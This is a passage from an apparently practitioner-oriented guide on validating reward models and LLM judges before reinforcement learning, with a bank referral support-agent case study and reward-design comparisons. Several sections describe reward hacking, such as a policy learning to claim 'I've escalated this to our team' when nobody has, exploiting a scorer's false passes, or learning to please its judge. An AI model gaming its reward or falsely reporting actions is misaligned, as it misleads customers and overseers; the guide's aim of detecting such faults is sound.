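| Works best when the standard is | Easy to describe | Easy to describe, with clear priorities | Easy to recognise but hard to describe |

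The judge's cost hardly matters for a single training run. At the prices assumed earlier, it could score the retailer's 80,000 replies for $280, far less than the $10,000 to $25,000 for 5,000 human comparisons. But if the retailer also used the judge on live traffic, to pick the best of eight replies to each of a million messages a month, it would cost $28,000 a month. A small reward model on the retailer's own machines would then probably pay for itself quickly.

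A principle-following model needs no new labels and is cheap to run at high volume. It was about as accurate as GPT-4.1 in Yu and colleagues' test, but companies can now prompt much stronger judges. It therefore mainly suits companies that have a high volume of text to judge or need to keep customers' messages on their own machines.

For most companies, how often the standard changes matters more than volume. If the retailer revises its tone guidelines every few months, a dedicated reward model will often be out of date. The retailer should put facts such as the length of the refund window in a document that the scorer reads, or check them with code, rather than train them into the reward model's weights.

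In the remaining case, the leads agree on which replies are better but can't explain their choices well enough for a judge to reproduce them. The retailer can test for this before paying for a large dataset by having the leads compare a few hundred pairs and giving the same pairs to a judge with the best written principles. If the judge agrees with the leads about as often as they agree with each other, a dedicated model would add little. If it agrees much less often, and revising the principles doesn't help, the retailer has good reason to collect several thousand comparisons and can use the first few hundred as the held-out test.

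## Checking the scorer before training on it

Training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer rewards, including the scorer's mistakes, so the retailer should look for those mistakes before training starts. To do this, it needs several hundred replies that it did not use to build the scorer, most of them written by the policy.

### Agreement with the support leads

Two leads each mark the same 500 replies as pass or fail, without seeing each other's marks or the scorer's. Their level of agreement with each other is again the target for the scorer. They then settle their disagreements, and the retailer compares the scorer's marks with the settled labels.

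The earlier warning about raw percentages applies to judges too. Suppose the leads pass 450 of the 500 replies, and Judge A passes all of them. Judge A agrees with the leads 90% of the time but has never caught a bad reply. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the leads and the judge kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Judge A agrees with the leads 90% of the time, but p_e is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. Judge B also agrees with the leads 90% of the time but makes different mistakes.

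| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad replies caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Good replies passed | 450 of 450 | 410 of 450 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 77.2% |
| κ | 0 | 0.56 |

Published results show milder versions of this gap. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a κ of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't explain all of that difference, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The raw figures also leave out comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

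Kappa also depends on how rare failures are. If half the replies in the test were bad and Judge B made mistakes at the same rates, its kappa would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends averaging the share of good replies that a judge passes and the share of bad replies that it catches. Judge B scores 86% on this measure and Judge A 50%, however common failures are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with two other statistics, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These suit measuring agreement between people when most of the labels are the same. But Judge A would score 0.80 and 0.89, so they don't help detect a judge that passes everything. The simplest fix is to add bad replies until they make up about half the test.

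The retailer should also calculate agreement for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with clinicians' consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall κ ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but κ for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The retailer's judge could likewise score refund deadlines well but warmth poorly.

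Giving the judge the same replies again tests whether its verdicts are stable, but a stable judge can still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' study, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest repeatability score (0.992), but it favoured the reply in one position about 69% of the time, even though every reply appeared in both positions. A judge that compares replies in pairs should therefore see each pair in both orders.

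### False passes and false failures

Judge B passes 10 of the 50 bad replies, a false-pass rate of 20%. It fails 40 of the 450 good ones, a false-failure rate of 9%. If these errors were random, they would mainly slow training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.71 for Judge B.

A scorer's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and the language model can learn it. If the scorer wrongly fails good replies that open with "Hi there", the model can drop the greeting and still score well. If the scorer instead wrongly passes any reply containing "I've escalated this to our team", even when nobody has, the model gains by writing it every time. A false pass that affects 1% of replies before training could affect most of them afterwards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or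 Collapse*, planted both kinds of mistake in an arithmetic checker, and only false passes did lasting damage, as a later section describes. However, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of programming tasks, says its results do not establish that false passes are inherently worse.

An ordinary sample may contain few of the false passes that matter most, so the retailer should search for them directly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this for code checkers by looking for answers that the checker accepts and a stricter one rejects. The retailer could ask its leads and a strong language model to write 150 replies that sound excellent but break a rule, then count how many the scorer passes. Even if it passes none, it might still pass bad replies of a kind the writers didn't think of.

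A reward model has no pass mark, so the test has to use pairs of replies to the same message, one that breaks a rule and one that complies. A false pass is a pair in which the rule-breaking reply scores higher.

### Changing one feature at a time

The retailer can change one feature of a reply and see whether the score changes. This tests what the scorer is responding to, which agreement figures don't show.

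| Feature | Change | Desired result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Add two sentences that repeat the answer | The score doesn't rise |
| Flattery | Open with "What a great question!" | The score doesn't rise |
| Formatting | Turn a paragraph into a bulleted list | The score moves the way the leads prefer |
| Confident tone | Change "should arrive" to "will arrive" when the date is uncertain | The score falls |
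| Dialect | Rewrite the customer's message in another dialect | The same reply still wins |

The dialect test changes the customer's message, and reward-model scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The retailer should therefore score the same two replies with each version of the message and check whether their ranking changes.

Changing only one feature is hard, because a language model that adds flattery may also tidy the grammar. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite exaggerates the feature and the second removes it, so the same model has rewritten both versions in the final pair. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features and had three people judge each pair.

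On average, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and for vague claims, both of which the models favoured much more than people did. The models also chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists too, so the choices differed in only about 15% of those pairs. A strong preference is a fault only if the organisation doesn't share it. The people in this comparison were members of the public, so a retailer that wants plain paragraphs would need to compare the models' choices with those of its own leads.

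Flattery affected prompted judges most. They preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. The retailer should therefore compare the scorer's choices with people's on each pair, as well as comparing the overall rates.

The evidence conflicts on whether length affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) in any of their 21 judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the features on which prompted judges differed most from people. Norman and colleagues' newer judges may be better, but the study used ordinary pairs and a single prompt, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

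In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six scorers, given no instructions about style, favoured confident or warm replies. Most preferred wordy, formal and difficult text, and GPT-4.1-Mini showed the clearest preference for confident wording. Most also preferred cold replies to warm ones, the opposite of what the retailer wants.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on mainstream American English and African American Language. When software translated the prompts and replies into African American Language, accuracy at picking the better reply fell by an average of 4 points. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal, but after translation it preferred the reply that disclosed the PIN. All 17 models also scored translated replies lower than the originals. But on pairs written by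 people, 11 of the 17 scored the African American Language version higher, some only slightly, so awkward machine translation may explain part of the lower scores. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that penalties for dialect varied with the task and the model. The retailer can't predict the direction of the bias and has to measure it.

If a scorer fails one of these tests, more training data can help. Bharadwaj and colleagues created new pairs in which the rejected reply exaggerated the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further on them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the training overcorrected. So it makes sense to fix only the faults that the retailer's own tests reveal, then run all the tests again.

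### RewardBench 2 and what a high rank means

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of scorers before the leads spend time on any of them. One of the most useful is *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. In most areas, the scorer has to pick the one correct reply out of four. The researchers checked replies differently in each area. For example, they used code for precise instructions and required two language models to agree for factual accuracy.

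Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop probably comes from the format, because a scorer must pick the best of four replies instead of the better of two. A scorer that is right 90% of the time with two replies would be right only 73% of the time with four, if its mistakes were independent. The top model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

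A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it does at best-of-n selection. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. The correlation between their benchmark scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

The benchmark score predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different branch of the model family than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers advise copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. For the retailer,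 that means starting from the same base model as its policy and adding its own comparisons to the training data.

A high rank is also weak evidence that a reward model can apply a house standard. RewardBench 2 has no category for tone, and its safety questions don't cover areas where users may disagree about what a model should do. A company often has to choose its own rules in those areas. Rankings also change from one benchmark to another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on general preferences but about 20th on questions with objectively correct answers.

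### Whether scorers follow a stated profile

A retailer that writes its standard into a judge's prompt needs the judge to follow that standard even when the judge's own preferences differ. EVALUESTEER tests this. Ghate and colleagues combined 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences to make 288 user profiles. GPT-4o wrote replies that took different positions on questions about topics such as religion and family, then rewrote them in each style. In each of 165,888 pairs, the scorers had to choose the reply that suited the profile.

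With the full profile of about 200 value statements and four style statements, even the best scorer was right less than 75% of the time. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is inflated because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly every time when given the relevant statements. Even so, the gap suggests that scorers struggle to find the relevant rule in a long document. For a refund question, the retailer should give its scorer the refund rules rather than the whole staff handbook.

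When one reply matched the profile's values and the other its style, the scorers chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. Cutting the profile to four statements of each type did not remove this preference. The scorers were more accurate when told whether values or style mattered more, which fits the RewardAnything result in the previous section. Without instructions, they also favoured secular positions, which would matter more to a religious charity than to most shops.

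The retailer can build a small version of this test from pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply is fair but curt, and the other is charming but leaves out a remedy the customer is entitled to. If the scorer often rates the charming reply higher, it doesn't yet reflect the company's priorities.

### What reward models memorise

A trained reward model can do well on held-out pairs for reasons unrelated to quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such reasons in two public datasets, PRISM and Community, with about 195,000 pairs in total. They trained the same small model on 25 different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was included in 20 training runs and left out of 5. They measured memorisation of a pair as the model's average probability of making the right choice when trained on that pair, minus its average probability when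 not. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, memorisation is 0.5.

The reward models memorised most on pairs where the person had strongly preferred one reply. Ideally, they would handle these easy cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult exceptions. They also learned incidental features of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, which has replies from 21 language models, they learned to recognise and favour the writing of particular models. In Community, memorisation was linked to a group of users recruited in a separate wave.

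On new pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple clues, such as whether a reply was longer or complied with the request. When the better reply was the shorter one or a refusal, they tended to get the pair right only after training on it. The study found these associations in models of modest size and doesn't prove what caused them, but a repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

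The retailer's held-out set should therefore include pairs in which both replies come from the policy, especially if the training pairs came from agents' edits. Some pairs should be labelled by a lead who labelled none of the training data. The set also needs cases that go against the easy patterns, such as a short reply that is better than a long one, or a correct refusal of a late refund that is better than an improper approval.

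### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose two scorers rank four replies in the same correct order. One scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. Both are perfectly accurate, but the first scorer's scores have 340 times the variance of the second's.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance slows training. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the time needed to improve the policy by a set amount, and that limit is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the second scorer's limit is about seven times as high.

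They also tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from a public dataset. They then made another scorer by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Scorer | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on public replies |
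| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on public replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate scorer in the last row improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, variance predicted true improvement well (a correlation of 0.83), while accuracy alone did not. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where a policy trained on an inaccurate scorer stops improving sooner and may get worse. For best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice.

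The third row shows the risk of testing on the wrong text. Of the three trained reward models, that one was the most accurate on public replies but the least accurate on the replies it would have to grade.

These experiments mainly used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so small gaps between scores still affect training, even though they may be only noise. The retailer can check by having the policy write eight replies to each of 200 messages and scoring every reply three times. If the three scores for one reply differ about as much as the scores for different replies to the same message, the policy will learn mostly from noise. A reward model usually gives a reply the same score every time, so repeated scoring won't reveal its noise. The leads should instead check whether they can see a difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring replies.

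### Thresholds a team could set

No study establishes pass marks for a house standard. The figures below are judgements, except for the limit on position bias, which comes from Norman and colleagues. The figures assume a test set in which about half the replies are bad.

| Check | Go ahead | Stop and fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leads' agreement with each other | κ of 0.6 or more | Below 0.4 |
| Scorer's agreement with the leads | κ no more than 0.1 below the leads' own | More than 0.2 below |
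| Agreement on any single criterion | κ of 0.5 or more | Below 0.4 |
| False passes on costly rules, such as forbidden promises | None in 150 attempts | Any |
| Other false passes | 10% or less | Over 20% |
| False failures | 20% or less | Over 30% |
| Position bias, for judges that compare pairs | Either position wins less than 60% of the time | 60% or more |
| One-feature pairs | Scorer prefers the changed version about as often as the leads do, within 10 points | Over 20 points apart |
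| Dialect | Order of replies changes no more often than after a neutral rewording | Over 5 points more often |
| Groups of eight replies with a real spread of scores | 80% or more | Below 50% |

If a result falls between the two columns, the retailer needs a larger sample or a small trial run. With only 50 rule-breaking replies, a false-pass rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If none of 150 rule-breaking replies passes, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the true rate for replies like those is below 2%.

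The remedy depends on which check fails. If the leads disagree with each other, they need to rewrite the standard. If only one criterion fails, the retailer can reword it or, where possible, check it with code instead. The retailer should relax the limit on costly false passes last, because training is likely to make replies that wrongly pass more common. It should also repeat the whole test on new replies during training, because these results cover only what the policy wrote before training began.

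## Training the language model: a customer-support case

T-Tech, a technology company, built a support agent for a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. In 2026 the agent replaced a scripted bot that sorted messages into 29 kinds of request and followed a fixed path for each. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the agent, including the versions that failed.

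The agent is based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It can look up a customer's applications and offers and search a knowledge base of company rules, but it can't change anything in the customer's account. It then answers, asks a question, hands the conversation to a human operator, or leaves the referral topic.

### Why the operators' replies were poor targets

The company had a large archive of replies by human operators, but these are imperfect examples for SFT because operators can see records that the agent can't. If an operator reads a payment date on an internal screen and tells the customer, a model that imitates the reply learns to state dates it can't look up.

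To measure the problem, the researchers built Walker, a language-model checker that splits each reply into factual claims and looks for evidence in the knowledge base and customer records available to the agent. Walker found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 claims, but only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies were free of unresolved claims or questions. About half of the unsupported claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Most of the operators' statements were probably still true, since a manual review found operator errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

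The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower than a quarter, because the researchers tuned Walker to report too many gaps rather than too few. In a check of 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates hold for the full set, about 18% to 19% of the claims lacked support.

Editors used the unsupported claims to improve the knowledge base. For example, operators were telling customers that a status would update within 96 hours, a rule that was missing from the agent's documents, so an editor added it. The researchers estimate that the editing took about five days, and developers spent another week on the agent's tools. The retailer could do the same with its support leads' replies, and the better documents would be useful even if it never trained a model.

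The researchers also tried to make the replies usable for SFT by having a language model rewrite each one in the operator's style, keeping only the supported claims. The agent trained on these rewrites addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for an agent that imitated filtered conversations by GPT-5.5, a larger commercial model. Removing an unsupported claim can leave a reply that is true but no longer answers the question.

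ByteDance had similar trouble with imitation when it built OlaMind, a customer-service model. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a version trained only to copy human replies made risky statements, such as promising too much, in 39.5% of cases on a test of risky conversations, compared with 8.7% for the full system.

T-Tech therefore stopped using operators' replies as text to copy and instead used their verified claims as a list of points to cover. If a reply makes four claims and three are verified, the agent can earn full coverage by conveying those three in its own words.

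### The reward, part by part

For most replies that contain text, the final reward is

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w_rule × w_traj

- p is precision, from 0 to 1. It measures how well the sources that the agent looked up in that conversation support the facts in its reply.
- c is coverage, also from 0 to 1. It measures how fully the reply conveys the operator's verified claims. It normally can't exceed a separate score for addressing what the customer wanted.
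- r is a bonus of up to 0.2 for reading the relevant sections of the knowledge base. It is proportional to p, so an agent that reads the right pages and then invents facts loses much of it.
- w_rule falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the reply breaks more rules, or more serious ones.
- w_traj is 1 unless the agent's output is malformed or very long.

For an invented reply with p = 0.9, c = 0.5, r = 0.1, w_rule = 0.8 and w_traj = 1, the first part is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.585. Adding the bonus of 0.1 gives 0.685, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a reward of 0.548.

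Halving precision would also halve the bonus, and the reward would fall by half to 0.274. Halving coverage instead would reduce the reward by only 23%, to 0.422. An unsupported claim therefore lowers the agent's reward more than an omission of similar size.

### How the reward took shape

The researchers found this formula by training several agents with GRPO, each on a different reward, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The training set had 4,270 past conversations, half of which required the knowledge base. A run of 40 steps, with 256 conversations per step and 8 attempts at each, produced 81,920 outputs to score, close to the 80,000 in the retailer's example.

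They compared the agents on 500 other conversations that the old bot had failed to handle. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that a judge flagged for an unsupported claim, a distortion of the evidence or a broken response rule. Intent match is the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need. The answer rate is the share of outcomes in which the agent answered instead of asking a question, handing over or leaving the topic.

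| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1, with the retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| F1, with the bonus and a rulebook gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| New core p(0.3 + 0.7c), with the bonus and gate | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
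| New core and bonus, with ten checks replacing the gate | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| The same, with the w_traj penalty (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

An agent rewarded only for precision could score well with a short, safe reply that left part of the question unanswered. Rewarding only coverage did not discourage the agent from inventing facts, and the judge flagged three quarters of its answers. F1, the harmonic mean 2pc/(p + c) of precision and coverage, is high only when both are high, and using it as the reward gave results between those of the other two. Also counting the operators' unverified claims would have raised intent match to 72.6%, but also hallucinations to 39.1%.

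Agents trained on F1 had nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base, so the researchers added the retrieval bonus. The bonus reduced hallucinations, but the agent also answered fewer questions. Doubling it pushed the hallucination rate back up to 30.7%, perhaps because more replies reached the maximum reward of 1 without being well grounded.

The rulebook gate dealt with statements that were true but forbidden. For example, the agent may be able to see the inviter's bonus but must not disclose it to the invited friend. A judge gave each reply a compliance score g, and the researchers multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g. The hallucination rate fell by 9.5 points, but some improvement was to be expected because the test also counted broken rules as hallucinations.

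The next change replaced F1, which treats precision and coverage as interchangeable. These invented replies show the difference:

| Reply | p | c | F1 | p(0.3 + 0.7c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well supported but incomplete | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Nearly complete but poorly supported | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fully supported, but covers none of the claims | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

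F1 scores the first two replies equally, but the new formula scores the well-supported one higher. It also gives some credit to a grounded reply that may be useful even though it makes different points from the operator's.

The largest improvement in intent match came from people's comments. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and described what was wrong, such as ignoring a customer's frustration or omitting when a bonus would arrive. The researchers grouped these comments, dropped matters of taste such as greetings, and wrote 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and flagged them significantly more often than operators' replies to the same customers. The retailer should make the same comparison with human replies, because a check that good human replies also fail may be measuring the wrong thing.

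Each check had a weight of 0.1 to 0.5, and the new penalty also included a small term for missing the customer's intent. Together these changes raised intent match by 10 points and the answer rate by 11, and cut hallucinations by about a third. The comparison can't separate the effect of the checks from that of the intent term.

### What the offline test could establish

The final agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6%, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for the best SFT agent. Training lowered the rate much more than automatic prompt optimisation, which only reduced it from the untrained model's 68.6% to 58.6%.

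But these percentages count only text answers, and the SFT agent gave one in 60.2% of conversations. Across all conversations, about 8.2% had a flagged answer from the SFT agent and about 7.6% had one from the final agent. The final agent's main advantage was that it answered far more customers without making more errors overall. However, its intent match was lower, at 71.5% compared with 80.4% for SFT and 86.0% for GPT-5.5.

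GPT-5.5 supplied both the training scores and the test results, so the agent might have learned to score well with that judge. To check, the researchers had three other models judge the final and SFT agents. All three ranked the final agent higher, but their estimates of its hallucination rate ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

The judge agreed poorly with human error labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 on 1,025 answers. The researchers reviewed every disagreement and found that the annotation software had corrupted currency symbols, which led annotators to mark good answers as wrong, and that annotators had also missed some omissions. Correcting for these problems raised kappa to 0.62, but the review still found 103 substantive errors that the judge had missed.

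### The live trials

T-Tech first ran a nine-day trial, randomly assigning 19,118 customers to five systems. Automation is the share of conversations that ended without a human operator. The last column comes from expert reviews of 800 conversations per trained model.

| System | Customers | Automation | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old bot | 3,789 | 63.3% | Baseline | Not reported |
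| GPT-5.5, prompted | 3,919 | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not reported |
| SFT | 3,821 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, rewarded for matching templates | 3,778 | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 3,811 | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The prompted commercial model automated slightly more conversations than any of the trained ones. T-Tech wanted its own model so that it could control running costs and avoid depending on an outside provider, and the trial supports training for those reasons. It doesn't show that training produced a better service than the best available model with a prompt.

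The company then compared the final agent with the old bot over eight days, with 17,745 conversations for the agent and 17,552 for the bot. Automation rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, below the company's limit of 5%.

A customer may give up on an automated conversation before the problem is solved. Some of those customers would probably come back, but the share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Satisfaction ratings were slightly lower with the agent (4.38 compared with 4.45), though the difference was not statistically significant and only about a tenth of conversations received a rating.

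The second trial also tested the knowledge base, the tools, the software around the model and the training all together. One tool, which the old bot lacked, could account for at most 2 of the 17.5 points gained. The first trial gives a better estimate of what reinforcement learning added, because the SFT agent was already automating 82.2% of conversations. Training with the final reward raised this by about 2 points, but most of the benefit was a reduction of roughly 70% in critical errors, which the automation rate doesn't show.

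These results cover one language, one organisation and a narrow subject, with an agent that could look things up but not act. Human review continued after the launch, and in the first few weeks assessors found errors, whether critical or not, in about 12% of the consultations they reviewed.

### The agent that won offline and lost with customers

The fourth system in the first trial is the most useful example for a retailer that wants a particular tone. Stoianov and colleagues had sorted past conversations into 15 scenarios and given each a template based on how operators answer, with placeholders for names and amounts. A judge scored how closely each reply followed the template's steps, level of detail and tone. This score, combined with a smaller one for addressing the customer's intent, replaced coverage in the F1 reward.

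The template-trained agent looked better in offline tests. GPT-5.5 compared the two GRPO agents' replies with the templates and preferred the template-trained agent in 74.2% of votes, excluding ties. That agent also scored higher when the judge marked replies one at a time (0.494 compared with 0.389). The comparison judge agreed reasonably well with the majority view of three people on 1,500 pairs (kappa of 0.63).

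With real customers, the same agent automated 78.6% of conversations and saved less than half as much operator time as the final agent, which automated 84.4%. The judge had agreed with people about which reply was better in a side-by-side comparison, but that comparison didn't identify the agent that could finish more conversations without an operator.

The trial doesn't prove that rewarding a house style makes a support agent worse, because the two agents also differed in how their rewards treated precision and in whether they used the ten checks. Offline, the template agent had a hallucination rate of 23.5% and answered fewer questions, and either could explain its results. A fair test of style would have added the template score to the final reward and changed nothing else.

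Intent match, the other offline measure of helpfulness, was no better at predicting automation. The final agent had the lowest intent match of the four new systems in the trial but the second-highest automation. The retailer should therefore test at least two candidates with customers, including one that scores slightly lower on tone but makes fewer mistakes.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

Most companies will want to reward several things at once, and the simplest method is to add the scores. Suppose the retailer weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3. A curt reply with every fact right scores 0.70. A warm reply with only 60% of its facts right scores 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72, so training favours the less accurate reply. If the retailer uses accuracy × (0.3 × warmth + 0.7) instead, the curt reply still scores 0.70 but the warm one drops to 0.60. T-Tech's formula uses the same structure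 to make precision more important than coverage.

Adding rewards can still work when the weights are large enough. OlaMind adds nine rewards, most with a weight of 1, and gives hallucination a weight of 3. A reply with an invented fact and full marks for everything else scores 3.2 out of a possible 6.2, the same as a reply with no invented facts and half marks on the other six main rewards. High marks elsewhere can therefore offset even this heavy penalty.

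Gao and colleagues removed the rewards one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the risk reward, risky statements rose from 8.7% to 16.2% of cases. Without the hallucination reward, hallucinations rose from 19.7% to 27.7% or 32.7% (the paper gives both figures). The general quality scores evidently weren't enough to prevent either problem. In live tests against the existing language-model service, the full system raised the rate at which users marked their problem as solved by 28.9% in about 14,100 community-support sessions and by 18.4% in about 8,800 livestream sessions.

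Reward weights don't always set priorities as a developer expects. In *GDPO*, an Nvidia study, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems in fewer than 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier to learn than mathematics, so the models learned it first and their accuracy initially fell. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

The researchers then used a gate, which gives a reply one reward only if it has earned another. Here, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. This reduced the incentive to be brief. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% on a set of hard competition problems, but fell by about a percentage point on three of the other four tests. The gate worked better with the paper's own variant of GRPO, which compares replies on each reward separately before combining the results.

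The variant addresses a weakness in how GRPO handles summed rewards. Suppose the retailer awards one point for accuracy and one for warmth, and compares two replies at a time. If the second reply earns no points, GRPO gives the first the same advantage whether it earns one point or two, because it divides by the standard deviation. Skipping the division, as T-Tech did, restores the difference in this case. But in one of Nvidia's tests with a small model, skipping it prevented the model from ever learning the required output format.

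Tencent's R³, a system that rewrites forbidden claims in video advertisements, used a gate that gave smaller rewards for few edits and coherent wording only if the advertisement's text passed the compliance check (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Compliance had a weight of 5 and the smaller rewards total at most 0.9, so a plain sum would also have ranked every compliant rewrite above every non-compliant one. The gate matters when all the rewrites in a group fail. Without it, GRPO would reinforce the failed rewrite with the fewest edits and could teach the model to leave violations in place.

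That example also shows that gated rewards provide no guidance when every reply in a group fails. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, recommends a gate that opens gradually as an answer improves, and warns against gating on something the model almost never achieves. T-Tech's rule penalty never falls below 0.4, so the gate never closes completely. The retailer might choose a lower minimum for forbidden promises, because at 0.4 an otherwise perfect reply that breaks a rule still outscores a compliant but weak one with a core score of 0.3.

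### Penalising length

T-Tech, ByteDance and Tencent left room for normal variation before a penalty began. ByteDance applied no penalty up to a reference length, after which the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at the end of a margin. With a reference of 100 tokens and a margin of 50, a 125-token reply would lose 0.5. Tencent's rewrites could change seven sentences before the reward for few edits began to fall. With a lower limit, the model left more violations in place, and with a much higher one, it rewrote too much.

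T-Tech set a limit of 5,000 tokens on everything the agent generated, including its reasoning, not just the reply the customer saw. GPT-5.5 had stayed within this limit in 99% of its conversations. Beyond it, the reward shrinks with the square of the excess, so an agent that generates 10,000 tokens keeps at most a quarter of the reward. However, when the researchers switched off reasoning in the finished agent, the hallucination rate rose from 8.6% to 15.3%.

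A retailer that wants brief replies also needs to guard against empty ones. Baidu's advertising system, RELATE, penalises text that is shorter or longer than a target range.

### When the rewards conflict

In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search advertisements that people would click on and then act on, for example by buying something. A separate model predicted how often people would do this (the conversion rate). The researchers added rewards one at a time.

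| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion | Diversity | Semantic quality |
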